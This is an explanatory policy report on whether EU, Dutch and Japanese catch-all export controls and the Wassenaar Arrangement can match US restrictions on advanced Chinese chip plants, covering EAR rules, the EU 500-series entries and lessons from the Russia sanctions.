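# Catch-all export controls in Europe and Japan, and whether they can match US chip restrictions

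## Export lists, catch-all controls and the question facing US allies

Export controls are laws that govern which goods, software and technology may leave a country and who may receive them. Their basic instrument is the export licence, which the UK government defines as permission to trade in controlled goods when the law would otherwise prohibit it. Much of the difficulty comes from dual-use items, which have both civil and military uses. Examples include machine tools, carbon fibre, navigation equipment, computer chips and the machines that make chips.

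A licence requirement obliges the exporter to apply before shipping, so that officials can review the sale and approve or refuse it. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, handles most dual-use applications. In Japan, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) does. In the European Union, one regulation applies directly in every member state, but each state runs its own licensing office and prosecutes its own violators (Bromley and Brockmann, *A Tale of Two Systems*, 2024).

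### How a list control works

Under a list control, the government publishes a list of entries describing products in technical terms, often with numerical thresholds, and any product that meets an entry needs an export licence. An entry for machine tools might cover every machine that positions its cutting head more accurately than a stated number of micrometres. Exporters can usually tell from the data sheet whether a product meets an entry, which makes lists attractive to companies and customs officers.

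Most entries on export control lists come from four informal groups of states that agree on what their members should control. One group covers nuclear technology, another chemical and biological technology, and a third missile technology. The fourth, the Wassenaar Arrangement, covers conventional arms and related dual-use goods. According to Bromley and Brockmann, the EU takes its common list only from these groups, though member states may add national entries. The United States also relies mainly on the groups but has become more willing to add items on its own.

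Control lists leave out most of what a country sells abroad. Brian Nilsson, a Commerce Department official, said in a talk on the US system that more than 95 per cent of US exports were not on any control list (Nilsson (2000), *"Catch All" Controls*). Most of these exports are harmless, but some are useful to a weapons programme. Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta, writing in 2024 for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), give two reasons why lists miss such goods. Technology can advance faster than drafters update the lists, and a product can fall outside a technical threshold but still serve the purpose the threshold was meant to prevent. Lowering the threshold has limited benefit, because it covers more ordinary trade and still leaves other products just below the new limit.

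### Why governments added catch-alls

A catch-all control requires a licence for unlisted items because of their end use, end user or destination. According to Nilsson, US officials realised from the 1970s onwards that their export controls, though among the broadest in the world, did not stop common goods from reaching builders of weapons of mass destruction (WMD). In the early 1980s they introduced a catch-all for items intended for nuclear end uses.

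The end of the Cold War brought large cuts to the lists, and the number of individual licences the United States processed fell from 175,000 in 1980 to fewer than 13,000 in 1999. In the same period, however, it emerged that Iraq had used low-level dual-use goods to make chemical and biological weapons and missiles. The United States responded with a wider catch-all, the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative. It allowed the government to keep the lists short, so that US firms could compete, while still controlling the few sales that mattered for proliferation.

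The same problem has since come up with conventional weapons. METI's *Update on Japan's Export Controls* (2025) reports that Japanese machine tools and electronic components have been used to make such weapons since Russia invaded Ukraine, and gives this as the reason for revising Japan's catch-all controls.

Nilsson explains that a catch-all control depends on the end use or end user of the equipment, not its capabilities. This makes a catch-all much broader than a list but much harder to apply, because the equipment's data sheet doesn't show how the buyer intends to use it.

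### The parts of a catch-all

Suppose a company makes a milling machine that is slightly too imprecise to meet any entry on its government's export control list. A trading firm abroad orders one, and the machine will end up in a factory that builds ballistic missiles. No list control applies to the sale, but a catch-all control might, depending on how the law defines a few elements.

Catch-all controls usually cover a wide range of items. The American WMD catch-alls apply to almost anything subject to US export rules, including a milling machine. Some catch-alls are narrower, such as a 2021 EU provision that covers only unlisted cyber-surveillance items and so would not apply to the machine, whatever its destination.

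Whether an item needs a licence often depends on both its end use and its destination. The archived Commerce Department page *Missile Technology* describes a US rule that requires a licence for an unlisted item if it will help to design, develop, produce or use rockets or drones with a range of at least 300 kilometres in or for one of a specified group of countries. Within that group, the rule also applies when the system's characteristics or use are unknown. For rockets and drones that will deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, it applies anywhere in the world. So the milling machine needs a licence if the factory builds a 1,000-kilometre missile in one of the specified countries. If the factory is known to build conventional artillery rockets with a range of 100 kilometres, this rule does not apply, and the government would need a different one, perhaps a catch-all for military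 end use. Military end use means a use connected with weapons or other military items, but the definition varies a good deal from law to law.

A rule can also target the end user. Suppliers need a licence to supply companies and institutions on the US Entity List, even if they can show that a particular order is for a harmless use.

Then something has to set the obligation off. The knowledge trigger obliges an exporter to seek a licence when it knows, or under some laws suspects, a forbidden end use. The standard of knowledge matters enormously in practice:

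- In the United States, Nilsson explained, an exporter "knows" if it has reason to believe that the goods will go to WMD activities. His example of a warning sign was a high-performance computer ordered for a small bakery.
- British law extends to suspicion. The UK government's *End-use controls applying to WMD-related items, including technical help* (2022) tells exporters to watch for customers who turn down routine installation or training, offer unusually good payment terms, or order more capability than the stated use requires.
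- For the EU's cyber-surveillance catch-all, SIPRI's researchers note, official guidelines read "aware" as positive knowledge of the intended misuse.

If a trading firm will not name the final site and does not want installation engineers, a British manufacturer has to report its suspicion. A manufacturer under a positive-knowledge standard could have the same doubts and no duty to act on them.

Under the informed trigger, the authority tells the exporter that it needs a licence. American exporters asked for something like this because they could not know which buyers worried the government. Nilsson described two channels, a letter to the company and the publication of a buyer's name in the official gazette. In the milling machine case, an intelligence service might identify the trading firm as a front for the missile factory. Once the licensing authority writes to the manufacturer, the manufacturer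 needs a licence, even if the order looked innocent. This is probably the more important trigger for a government that wants to use a catch-all as an instrument of policy, since it does not depend on what a sales department notices.

The last element is the licensing policy, the standard by which officials decide applications. In guidance from 2006, the British Department of Trade and Industry (DTI) separated the decision to invoke the control, which means requiring a licence, from the decision to issue or refuse that licence. British officials now decide case by case. They consider, among other things, whether the destination has a weapons programme, how useful the item would be to that programme, whether the stated end use is credible and how likely diversion is. The milling machine would presumably fail on all of these. Many real cases are less clear. The UK government says that most refusals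 in this field concern items on the international lists.

Two countries with identical catch-all controls could still have very different exports, depending on how they decide licence applications. Allen and Goldston (2025) point out in *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, that US officials generally review sales of controlled chips to China under a presumption of denial, which makes the licence requirement close to a ban. They note that an EU member state, by contrast, may approve every application it receives.

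### What a chip plant buys

Chip plants, or fabs, build circuits on silicon wafers layer by layer. Ashley Lin describes the cycle in *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, written for the Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University. Deposition tools add a thin film of material to the wafer. Lithography tools draw the circuit pattern, etching tools carve it into the permanent layer, and cleaning tools remove leftover material. Other machines flatten the wafer between steps, dozens of times for each chip. Inspection and measurement tools check the results throughout, because tiny flaws can ruin the structures.

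*Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025), the US House Select Committee on the CCP's report on an investigation into equipment sales to China, stresses that chipmakers depend on toolmakers for maintenance and servicing and cannot keep their production lines competitive without them. A fab needs spare parts and visiting engineers for as long as it runs, so a government that wants to constrain an existing plant can restrict these as well as sales of new machines.

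Five companies hold an estimated 80 to 85 per cent of the chipmaking equipment market, according to the committee. Three are American: Applied Materials, which sells most kinds of tool except lithography; Lam Research, which is strong in etching and deposition; and KLA, which specialises in inspection and process control. ASML of the Netherlands makes lithography machines, and Tokyo Electron of Japan makes tools for coating, etching, deposition and cleaning. The same five led the market in 2025, when worldwide sales reached $136.2 billion, according to TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*. ASML accounted for $27.5 billion of that, and it remains the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography, which is used to make the most advanced chips.

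National market shares differ by type of tool. According to figures for 2024 from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Dutch firms had 79 per cent of the lithography market and Japanese firms 17 per cent, while American firms supplied very little. In deposition, the United States led with 61 per cent, followed by Japan with 15 per cent and the Netherlands with 11 per cent. In dry etching, the type mostly needed for advanced chips, American firms had 59 per cent and Japanese firms 29 per cent. No single government can therefore cut off the whole supply.

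Much of this dominance exists because the machines are hard to build. Chinese toolmakers have advanced fastest where the technology is simpler. They tied with Japan for first place in dry stripping tools, a small market of about $300 million, but held less than 1 per cent of the market for atomic layer deposition tools, which lay down films one layer of atoms at a time. Dry etching is a partial exception, as the Chinese share rose by nine percentage points in five years to 11 per cent. The leading firms also depend on specialist suppliers that a newcomer would have to replace. ASML buys its lenses and mirrors from one German company, Carl Zeiss SMT, and has told investors that it would effectively have to stop business if that supply were cut off for long.

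### Kinds of plant and kinds of machine

Since October 2022 the United States has required licences for otherwise uncontrolled items that will help to produce advanced-node chips in China (those made with a process beyond thresholds in US export rules, originally 16 nanometres or below for logic chips). This facility-based control restricts nearly all supplies to a given kind of plant, whatever the item. The Netherlands and Japan have mostly responded by adding particular kinds of machine to their control lists. An American supplier therefore needs a licence to send an advanced Chinese plant a replacement pump or an etching tool that falls just outside every list entry, while a Dutch or Japanese supplier may need none.

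Catch-all controls seem the obvious way to close that gap, since they are meant to cover unlisted goods. The question is whether the Netherlands, other EU states and Japan can use their existing catch-all powers to stop unlisted equipment, parts and services from reaching the plants that US rules target, and whether they would choose to.

Whether US allies can match US chip restrictions is a legal question. Allen and Goldston find that allied end-use controls are limited to WMD and military applications, with the possible exception of the EU's cyber-surveillance rule. These controls clearly cover exports to a missile factory, but it is less clear whether they cover exports to a commercial chip plant that sells mainly to phone makers and perhaps also to a defence contractor. The answer depends largely on how close a connection to weapons each law requires.

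Whether allies would match US chip restrictions is a matter of policy. The Dutch and Japanese governments used existing powers in 2023 to control chip equipment outside the multilateral lists, so a lack of legal authority cannot fully explain the gap between their controls and Washington's. Allen and Goldston leave open how much of the rest is due to clumsy American diplomacy and how much to allied reluctance. Allies have some financial reason to be reluctant. Chinese customers spent $38 billion with the five big toolmakers in 2024, 39 per cent of the companies' combined revenue, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. Kevin Wolf, a former US export control official, told Congress in 2023 that allies needed much wider legal authorities and would also have to believe that new types of control served their own security.

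The two halves of the question overlap somewhat, because a government that wants to act may read its own law generously, but they call for different remedies. If a ministry lacks the power, its parliament has to change the law, whereas someone has to persuade or override a ministry that has the power but declines to use it. The MATCH Act, a US bill, would override allies that lack comparable restrictions by extending US controls to their equipment. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that the Dutch government strongly opposes the bill.

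## What US end-use controls cover that allied lists do not

The US controls on Chinese chip plants are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), BIS's rules for dual-use exports. They apply only to items "subject to the EAR", meaning items over which the United States claims jurisdiction. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines these as everything in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is, and some foreign-made goods that depend on American parts, software or technology. An item subject to the EAR needs a licence only if another rule requires one. For chip plants, the main such rule is section 744.23.

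### Which items and which plants

Section 744.23 of the EAR requires a licence for any item subject to the EAR if the exporter knows that the item will help to develop or produce chips at a plant where advanced-node production takes place (BIS, *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, last updated February 2025). The rule covers plants in Macau and in countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

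"Any item" includes unlisted goods, so a length of pipe or a drum of cleaning fluid needs a licence on the same terms as an etching machine. Goods that are not used to make chips, such as canteen chairs, would not need one.

The US control applies even to items used to make older chips, as long as the same plant also makes advanced ones. If a facility runs a 7-nanometre line beside a 28-nanometre line, a pump for the older line also needs a licence.

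Section 744.23 doesn't require the exporter to consider weapons at all. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) justifies the control by arguing that advanced chip production supports China's military modernisation and its WMD programmes, and that Chinese policy deliberately removes barriers between civilian and defence industry. But these reasons are not part of the rule's test, so a plant that sells only phone chips is covered just as a plant with an army contract is. The lack of a weapons test is the largest difference from the allied end-use controls that Allen and Goldston reviewed.

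The rule does not count assembly, testing or packaging as production if they leave the chip's technology level unchanged, so packaging advanced chips does not by itself make a plant an advanced one. The section also covers chip design software when the exporter knows that the customer will use it to design an advanced-node chip for production in China.

Section 744.23 also covers supplies to companies that develop or build chipmaking equipment in China, to make it harder for them to replace the foreign machines that advanced plants can no longer buy. For these toolmakers, only items on the US control list need a licence, so an American supplier could send an unlisted pump to a Chinese toolmaker without a licence, but not to an advanced plant. The rule also covers indirect supply. An American company needs a licence to sell a listed component to a Malaysian firm if it knows the firm will build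 the component into an assembly for a Chinese toolmaker's machines. It also needs one to supply a factory that a Chinese toolmaker runs outside China.

### When the exporter cannot tell what a plant makes

Under the plant rule, a supplier that knows, or has reason to believe, that a plant makes advanced chips needs a licence for everything that will be used in chip production there. The rule requires no licence if the supplier knows that the plant makes only older chips.

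A supplier may well not know what a plant makes, since a chipmaker can run several plants and say little about each one's output. The licence requirement then covers only the production equipment, materials, software and technology in Category 3 (electronics) of the US control list. For example, an American company that cannot find out what a Chinese plant makes can still send it an unlisted pump, but must apply for a licence to send a listed deposition tool, even if the tool's list entry would not otherwise require one for China.

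Section 744.23 gives sellers of chip tools a commercial reason to investigate their customers, because a supplier that cannot tell what its customer does has to apply for a license until it finds out. Under a positive-knowledge standard, the same supplier may be better off not asking.

BIS expects exporters, including suppliers of unlisted goods, to check each transaction for "red flags", circumstances suggesting that the goods may be going to an inappropriate end use, end user or destination. Its December 2024 rule added eight red flags to the official guidance.

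### Licensing policy and foreign-owned plants

Officials review applications for Chinese-owned plants with a presumption of denial. For advanced plants, BIS does not let exporters use any of the licence exceptions that allow certain shipments without an application.

Foreign-owned plants in China fall under the same licence requirement, but officials start from a presumption of approval if the owner has its headquarters in the United States or a partner country, such as South Korea, and no Chinese company holds a majority. The exporter still has to apply, and officials can attach conditions or change their minds. BIS has also provided a temporary general licence for less restricted parts used in toolmaking where a company from the United States or a partner country directs the work in China.

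Under a third policy, officials review an American application case by case, without the presumption of denial, if a foreign-made item performs the same function as the American one and is not subject to the licence requirements of section 744.23. For example, if a Japanese company can sell an advanced Chinese plant a cleaning tool that needs no US licence, an American competitor has a better chance of approval to sell an equivalent tool. Officials can still refuse, but a gap in allied controls can loosen the US controls as well as undercut them.

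### Americans, named buyers and official notices

A chip plant needs people's work as well as goods, and section 744.6 restricts some of that work. BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) notes that the October 2022 controls extended to certain activities of "US persons" (broadly, American citizens, permanent residents and companies) that support the development or production of certain chips in China. US jurisdiction over these activities applies wherever the person is, so in principle it can cover an American's work on a machine that is itself outside US jurisdiction. To match this, an ally would need power over what its own engineers do abroad as well as over the goods it exports.

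The Entity List lets sellers check a buyer's name instead of investigating its production line. Companies that commented on the earlier rules had asked the government to identify the advanced plants publicly, because they struggled to work out which plants were covered. BIS agreed that this would help, and in December 2024 it added chipmakers and toolmakers to the list. Some of these companies are marked Footnote 5, which extends US jurisdiction to certain foreign-made equipment that they buy. The plant rules in section 744.23 do not apply to companies with this marking, because the Entity List sets its own licence requirements for them.

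A listed company can get around a list of names by buying through a subsidiary with a different name. BIS tried to prevent this in September 2025 with its affiliates rule, which extended the restrictions to any foreign company that listed parties own by 50 per cent or more. The compliance-data company Kharon explains that listed owners' stakes are added together, so if one listed company owns 35 per cent of a firm and another owns 15 per cent, the rule covers that firm and any company in which it holds half the shares. An exporter that knows of a listed owner but cannot establish the size of the owner's stake would have to obtain a licence.

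The affiliates rule is not in force. The United States suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025 as a result of trade talks with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then extended the suspension until 10 January 2027. The suspension has limited effect on advanced plants, since section 744.23 applies to an unlisted subsidiary that runs one. It matters more for a listed chipmaker's subsidiaries that run older plants, because exporters can often supply them without a licence. But BIS has warned, Kharon notes, that using a subsidiary as a front for a listed company would probably break the law.

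Section 744.23 also has an informed trigger. BIS may tell a company, individually or through a published amendment, that supplies to a customer need a licence because of an unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to, a forbidden end use. An official can give this notice orally, with written confirmation within two working days. An exporter that has received no notice must still comply with the rest of the section.

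### How US rules apply to foreign-made machines

US end-use controls can affect a machine made in the Netherlands or Japan because the US has two ways of extending its jurisdiction beyond American goods.

One US rule covers foreign-made products based on their American content. For China, a product normally becomes subject to the EAR if controlled American parts make up more than 25 per cent of its value. Under this rule, a $50 million machine would be covered if it contained $15 million of such parts, but not if it contained $10 million. BIS has removed this minimum for some products, so a single controlled American component is enough.

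The other is the foreign direct product rule, which depends on the technology used to make the product. There are several versions for different goods and buyers. The version for chipmaking equipment, which BIS introduced in December 2024, covers a specified set of controlled tools on their way to China and other arms-embargoed countries. A tool falls under it in any of three cases:

- The tool is the direct product of certain US technology or software.
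- The plant that made the tool, or an essential piece of equipment in that plant, is itself a product of such technology.
- The tool contains a component that came from such a plant.

The third case is extremely broad because the component can be a chip. For example, a Japanese etching machine meets the test if it contains one controller chip from a Taiwanese plant that relies on deposition tools built with the specified US technology. This is true even if Japanese engineers designed the whole machine and it has no American parts. American companies lead several segments of the equipment market, so probably few modern machines fall outside the test.

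A related version covers a wider range of chip equipment, but only for certain buyers: companies with the Footnote 5 marking and, in the text in force in August 2026, any plant in China that makes advanced logic chips or advanced DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. BIS can also inform companies directly that these rules give it jurisdiction over particular foreign-made items.

Even so, the United States claims authority over only some of what a foreign supplier might send to an advanced plant. Both versions cover only equipment with an entry on the US control list. A Japanese pump with no entry is subject to the EAR only if it contains enough controlled American content. An ally that matched section 744.23 in full would therefore restrict some of its own goods that the United States does not currently try to control.

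BIS is still extending this approach. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence for advanced chips when the exporter knows they will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The law firm Morrison Foerster points out in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that exporters cannot rely on a minimum threshold for US content here either. The Commerce Department added that it might respond to countries that tolerate evasion by imposing import restrictions or new licence requirements on advanced chips.

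### Which allies are exempt

A foreign-made tool can fall under US jurisdiction without needing a US licence, because the regulations exempt a list of countries from certain licence requirements for chipmaking equipment. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742*, which reproduces the list, includes Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany and Italy. The exemption also covered Japan and the Netherlands when BIS introduced the equipment rule in December 2024. The version of the rule for Footnote 5 companies and advanced plants has its own exclusions, in section 744.11. Because of these exemptions, Japan and the Netherlands, the two allies that matter most, still largely decide what their toolmakers may sell. The MATCH Act would put pressure on this arrangement.

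Section 734.4(a)(3) contains a narrower exemption for a class of immersion lithography machine, which draws circuit patterns through a layer of water. The 25 per cent minimum normally disappears if such a machine is going to a plant that will use it for advanced logic chips. One controlled American component would then make a Dutch machine subject to the EAR, and section 744.23 would require a US licence. The minimum remains, however, if the country from which the machine was first exported has it "specified on an export control list".

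BIS names the two countries that meet this condition, Japan and the Netherlands, in a footnote. Japan added the equipment to its list in July 2023, and the Netherlands did so in September 2024, when it listed ASML's 1970i and 1980i scanners. The footnote in an older version of the provision named only Japan.

A catch-all would not satisfy this condition. Suppose the Dutch government had left the scanners off its list and had instead required ASML to seek a licence for every sale to an advanced Chinese plant, then refused every application. No scanner would have reached those plants, but on the wording of section 734.4(a)(3) the zero minimum would still have applied, because the scanners were on no list. A government that listed the scanners and approved every sale would meet the condition, because the provision sets no requirement for how the ally decides applications.

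Perhaps BIS chose this wording because anyone can check a published list, while a confidential order to one company is hard to verify from abroad. The wording gives an allied ministry that wants to keep its companies' sales outside US control an incentive to list a machine, even where a catch-all would stop the same shipments. This incentive applies to only one class of machine. The broader exemption names countries, so BIS could in principle grant it to an ally that relied on a catch-all.

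### A checklist for comparing allied rules

| Feature | US standard | What to check in an allied law |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Any item subject to the EAR for an advanced plant; only listed items for a Chinese toolmaker | Can the government require a licence for any unlisted item, or only for some types? |
| Plant | Any plant in China with advanced-node production, whoever its customers are | Must the plant have a link to weapons or the military, and how close a link? |
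| Knowledge | Reason to believe is enough; for chip equipment, materials, software and technology, so is not knowing what the plant makes; officials can also notify an exporter | Does suspicion count, does uncertainty create a duty to apply, and can officials inform an exporter? |
| Servicing | Licences for spare parts, software and technology, plus limits on support by US persons | Does the law cover repair and technical help, including work that engineers do abroad? |
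| Components | Unlisted parts for advanced plants; listed parts for Chinese toolmakers, including indirect supply | Can the government stop parts that go to a toolmaker or pass through a third country? |
| Licensing policy | Presumption of denial for Chinese-owned plants, approval for many foreign-owned ones, case-by-case review where a foreign equivalent is available | Is there a stated policy, and do officials refuse applications in practice? |
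| Territorial reach | US goods anywhere and some foreign-made equipment, with exemptions for named allies | Does the control apply only to exports from the ally's own territory? |

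## What the Wassenaar Arrangement permits and where it stops

The Wassenaar Arrangement has no common rule on advanced chip plants, though it would be the natural place for one because the United States, the Netherlands and Japan all belong to it. Its members agree on lists of items to control, and each government then decides by itself what to license.

### Common lists, separate decisions

The Arrangement replaced COCOM, the Cold War body through which Western governments restricted exports to the communist bloc. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015), COCOM's 17 members agreed in November 1993 to end it because its East-West focus was outdated. They brought in Russia and several of its former allies, and 33 states founded the Arrangement in July 1996. It now has 42 members, including Ukraine, India, South Korea and every EU state except Cyprus, but not China.

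COCOM targeted particular states, whereas Wassenaar's founding text rules out directing the Arrangement "against any state or group of states" or impeding genuine civil trade.

Members change the lists by consensus, so any one of the 42 can block a new entry. Licensing is the "sole responsibility" of each member. The Dutch government needs Russia's agreement to add a new kind of etching machine to the Wassenaar lists, but it can refuse a licence for a listed machine, or control an unlisted one under Dutch law, without any other member's agreement.

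### The 2003 Statement on unlisted goods

In 2003 the members adopted a Statement of Understanding on unlisted dual-use items, which appears in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Compilation of Best Practice Documents* (2018). They undertook to have a narrow catch-all in their own laws. It applies to destinations under a binding UN arms embargo, or under a regional arms embargo that binds the member or that the member has chosen to follow. The exporter needs a licence when its authorities tell it that the goods are or may be intended, "entirely or in part", for a military end use.

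The knowledge trigger is weaker. An exporter must notify the authorities if it is aware of a military end use, but not if it only suspects one. Once notified, the authorities decide whether to require a licence.

The Statement defines military end use as use "in conjunction with" an item on the member's own military list. This definition is only a guide, and members may write their own.

Suppose a Dutch company wants to sell an unlisted pump to a Chinese plant that makes 7-nanometre phone chips. Wassenaar's undertaking on unlisted goods could apply only through a regional arms embargo such as the EU's, because China can veto any UN embargo against itself and the American embargo is a national one. The end use is also an obstacle to applying the undertaking, because phone chips are not on a military list.

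The case is harder if the plant also makes chips for missile guidance units. A guidance unit is a military item, and the words "in part" mean that the plant's civil production doesn't by itself exempt the pump. But the pump only serves a machine that makes a chip that goes into the unit. It is unclear whether that counts as use "in conjunction with" the unit, and a ministry could probably defend either answer.

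The Statement neither requires members to control supplies to advanced chip plants nor forbids them to do so. Members kept the right to restrict exports "for other reasons of public policy", taking the Arrangement's principles into consideration. A government that dislikes the American plant rule could argue that it contradicts the founding text by singling out China and harming civil production. The argument is reasonable politically but weak legally, because the same text leaves every measure to national law and discretion. The United States has had its plant rule since 2022 and is still a member.

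Alongside the Statement, members adopted a list of warning signs for exporters, which they revised in 2018. Several would apply to sales of chip equipment: a buyer with military connections who states a civil use, an installation site with severely restricted access, or an order for more spare parts than the stated use requires. Members say these signs call for closer scrutiny, not automatic refusal.

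### Supplying what another member has refused

Members report their arms transfers to each other twice a year. They also report when they transfer, or refuse to transfer, certain listed dual-use items to non-members. One member's refusal does not bind the others, so if the Netherlands refuses to license a listed machine for a Chinese plant, Japan may approve an essentially identical sale the next day.

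A Wassenaar member such as Japan may have to notify all the others when it approves an export that another member has refused in the previous three years. This duty covers only items on the Sensitive and Very Sensitive lists, two subsets of the dual-use list. The notice is due after the approval, preferably within 30 days and at most within 60, so it can expose undercutting but can't prevent it.

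Wassenaar requires even less reporting for unlisted goods. Members decided in 2003 to exchange information on relevant refusals under their catch-all controls, but the Statement does not require a member to report that it has approved such a sale after another refused it. The Dutch government could refuse to license the pump and never learn through Wassenaar that a Japanese company had supplied one. Notifications also go to every member, including Russia, so some governments are presumably careful about what they include.

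### Russia's veto

Jasper Helder of the law firm Akin writes in *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (2025) that Russia has consistently vetoed additions to the Wassenaar list since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The law firm Pillsbury calls progress "effectively stalled" in *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025).

Both descriptions are a little too strong, because members have kept changing the lists. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) reported only that work on the lists had "progressed", but the chair's statements for 2023 and 2024 reported that members had updated them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, was more careful in the memorandum to its draft list update, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/…* (2025). It wrote that members of the various export control groups agreed few changes in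 2024 because Russia's behaviour made decisions difficult.

The latest plenary with a published outcome took place on 3 and 4 December 2025. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), members revised entries on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, among others. They removed some temperature sensors and underwater lighting systems that no longer had military significance. The chair named no chip equipment. Members can apparently still maintain the existing control lists, but governments that want new controls on chip tools have had to pursue them outside the Arrangement. The next plenary, the Arrangement's thirtieth anniversary meeting, is due in Vienna in December 2026, and no outcome was public by 5 December.

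Like-minded governments can get around the veto by adding the blocked entries to their own control lists. Pillsbury names the Netherlands, Germany, Italy, France and Finland among the EU states that did so, and Helder adds Spain. The UK introduced its own entries in 2024. But within the EU's single market, this meant the same machine could need a licence from one member state and not from its neighbour.

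### The EU's 500-series

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) came into force on 15 November 2025 and replaced much of the patchwork with common EU entries, known as the 500-series because of their numbering. For example, the older entry for chipmaking equipment is 3B001, and the new one is 3B501.

The legal basis required a creative reading of Article 17(1) of the EU's dual-use regulation, which lets the Commission amend the common list in line with commitments that member states "have accepted as members of" the international groups. This had meant copying the groups' decisions into the list. Helder notes that a January 2024 Commission White Paper raised the possibility of also using the article for items that a few members of the groups had blocked.

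On 23 May 2025 the member states informed the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments to control additional items, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission treated this as sufficient, though Wassenaar had not adopted the entries. That reading is open to question, partly because Cyprus is not in Wassenaar. But the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* (2025) notes that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents member governments, had two months to object before publication. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) argues for keeping the power to make such updates for another five years.

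The method removes Russia's veto, but a single reluctant EU government may still be able to hold up an entry, since the Commission acted after all 27 governments had agreed.

Most of the new chip-equipment controls are highly specific:

| Equipment | What brings it under control |
|---|---|
| Lithography scanners | Able to print features of 45 nanometres or less, with layers aligned to within 1.50 nanometres (or any light source with a wavelength below 193 nanometres) |
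| Dry etching tools | Remove silicon-germanium at least 100 times as readily as silicon; or combine pulsed radio-frequency power, gas valves that switch in under 300 milliseconds and a wafer holder with 20 or more separately controlled temperature elements |
| Deposition tools | Designed for specified processes, such as certain ways of laying down tungsten, cobalt or ruthenium |
| Epitaxy tools, which grow crystalline layers | For silicon or silicon-germanium, with a pre-cleaning chamber and a deposition chamber that works below 685 °C |
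| Masks and pellicles for extreme ultraviolet lithography | Masks that carry the circuit pattern, if made for certain chips; all specially designed pellicles, the membranes that protect masks |
| Scanning electron microscopes | Meet a set of imaging thresholds; includes microscopes for recovering a chip's design |

The lithography entry shows how much can depend on one constant. Both 3B001 and 3B501 calculate the smallest feature that a scanner can print as

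smallest feature = wavelength × K ÷ numerical aperture

where the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can use. In 3B001, K is 0.35. An immersion scanner with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an aperture of 1.35 therefore scores about 50 nanometres, which is above the 45-nanometre limit, and escapes control. In 3B501, K is 0.25, so the same machine scores about 36 nanometres and meets that part of the test. It must also align layers to within 1.50 nanometres, so a scanner that managed only 1.6 would remain outside the entry. The presentation *EU Export Controls regulatory updates* gives ASML's deep ultraviolet machines as its example of what the new entry covers.

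The 500-series is still a list control and has the usual gaps. Entry 3B501 covers "specially designed components and accessories", so a part made for a listed scanner needs a licence, but a standard pump doesn't. The EU list also exempts the minimum technology needed to install, operate, maintain or repair equipment that is uncontrolled or that the authorities have already licensed. A manufacturer with a licence for a scanner can therefore share the basic repair instructions without a second licence.

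The list also does not name China or distinguish between kinds of plant. Pillsbury points out that a general authorisation covers most listed items, including the new ones, for destinations such as the United States, the UK and Japan. It does not cover sales to South Korea, Taiwan or China. Any difference in how EU governments treat these three destinations comes from licensing policy.

The EU has since used the same method again. *Check your material master* (2026), by the trade-software company AEB, says that an update in force since 20 November 2026 added equipment for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium, for extreme ultraviolet lithography and its masks, and for cleaning single wafers. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the changes combined decisions of the international groups with additional commitments by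 member states.

The UK replaced its 2024 entries with its own version of the 500-series, which took effect on 16 December 2025. Japan's nearest counterpart is the set of chip equipment controls it added to its national list in July 2023. Pillsbury describes the American, British and EU rules as converging but warns that their scopes are not identical, so companies still have to check each product against each list.

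Repeating this process every year would bring more machines under control but would not produce a facility-based control. Article 17 lets the Commission amend lists of items and the scope of general authorisations, but not the EU's catch-all, which is in Article 4 of the same regulation.

### What the Russia sanctions required

Allied governments have gone much further against Russia. After the 2022 invasion, the EU and its partners broadly matched American export restrictions without waiting for Wassenaar, by banning long lists of goods and naming military end users. The EU did this mainly through sanctions law, which the Council adopts as foreign policy. The dual-use regulation had a smaller role. In May 2022 the Commission removed Russia from the destinations that EU general authorisations covered.

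Sanctions law can name buyers, as the US Entity List does, which avoids much of the difficulty with end use. On 25 November 2026 the Council added 15 entities to its list of Russian military-industrial buyers that face stricter limits on dual-use goods and advanced technology (The Brussels Times' *Russia's military suppliers face stricter EU trade restrictions, one entity delisted* (2026)). It also removed one that had changed its behaviour and given credible assurances. *EU adopts its largest-ever package of sanctions listings* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), describes a far larger package against almost 1,600 people and entities in Russia's military industry.

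The restricted goods also don't need a direct connection to weapons. According to the European Court of Auditors' *EU trade sanctions against the Russian Federation* (2026), one aim of the sanctions is to degrade Russia's industrial capacity in the medium term. This is close to the reasoning behind the American plant rule. So EU law can accommodate broad restrictions on industry, given the political will.

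The auditors found that the sanctions had largely stopped direct exports of the goods that Russia's military needs most. But circumvention continues, and uneven enforcement lets companies look for the most lenient member state. Europe would probably face the same problems with broad controls on China, even if its governments agreed on them.

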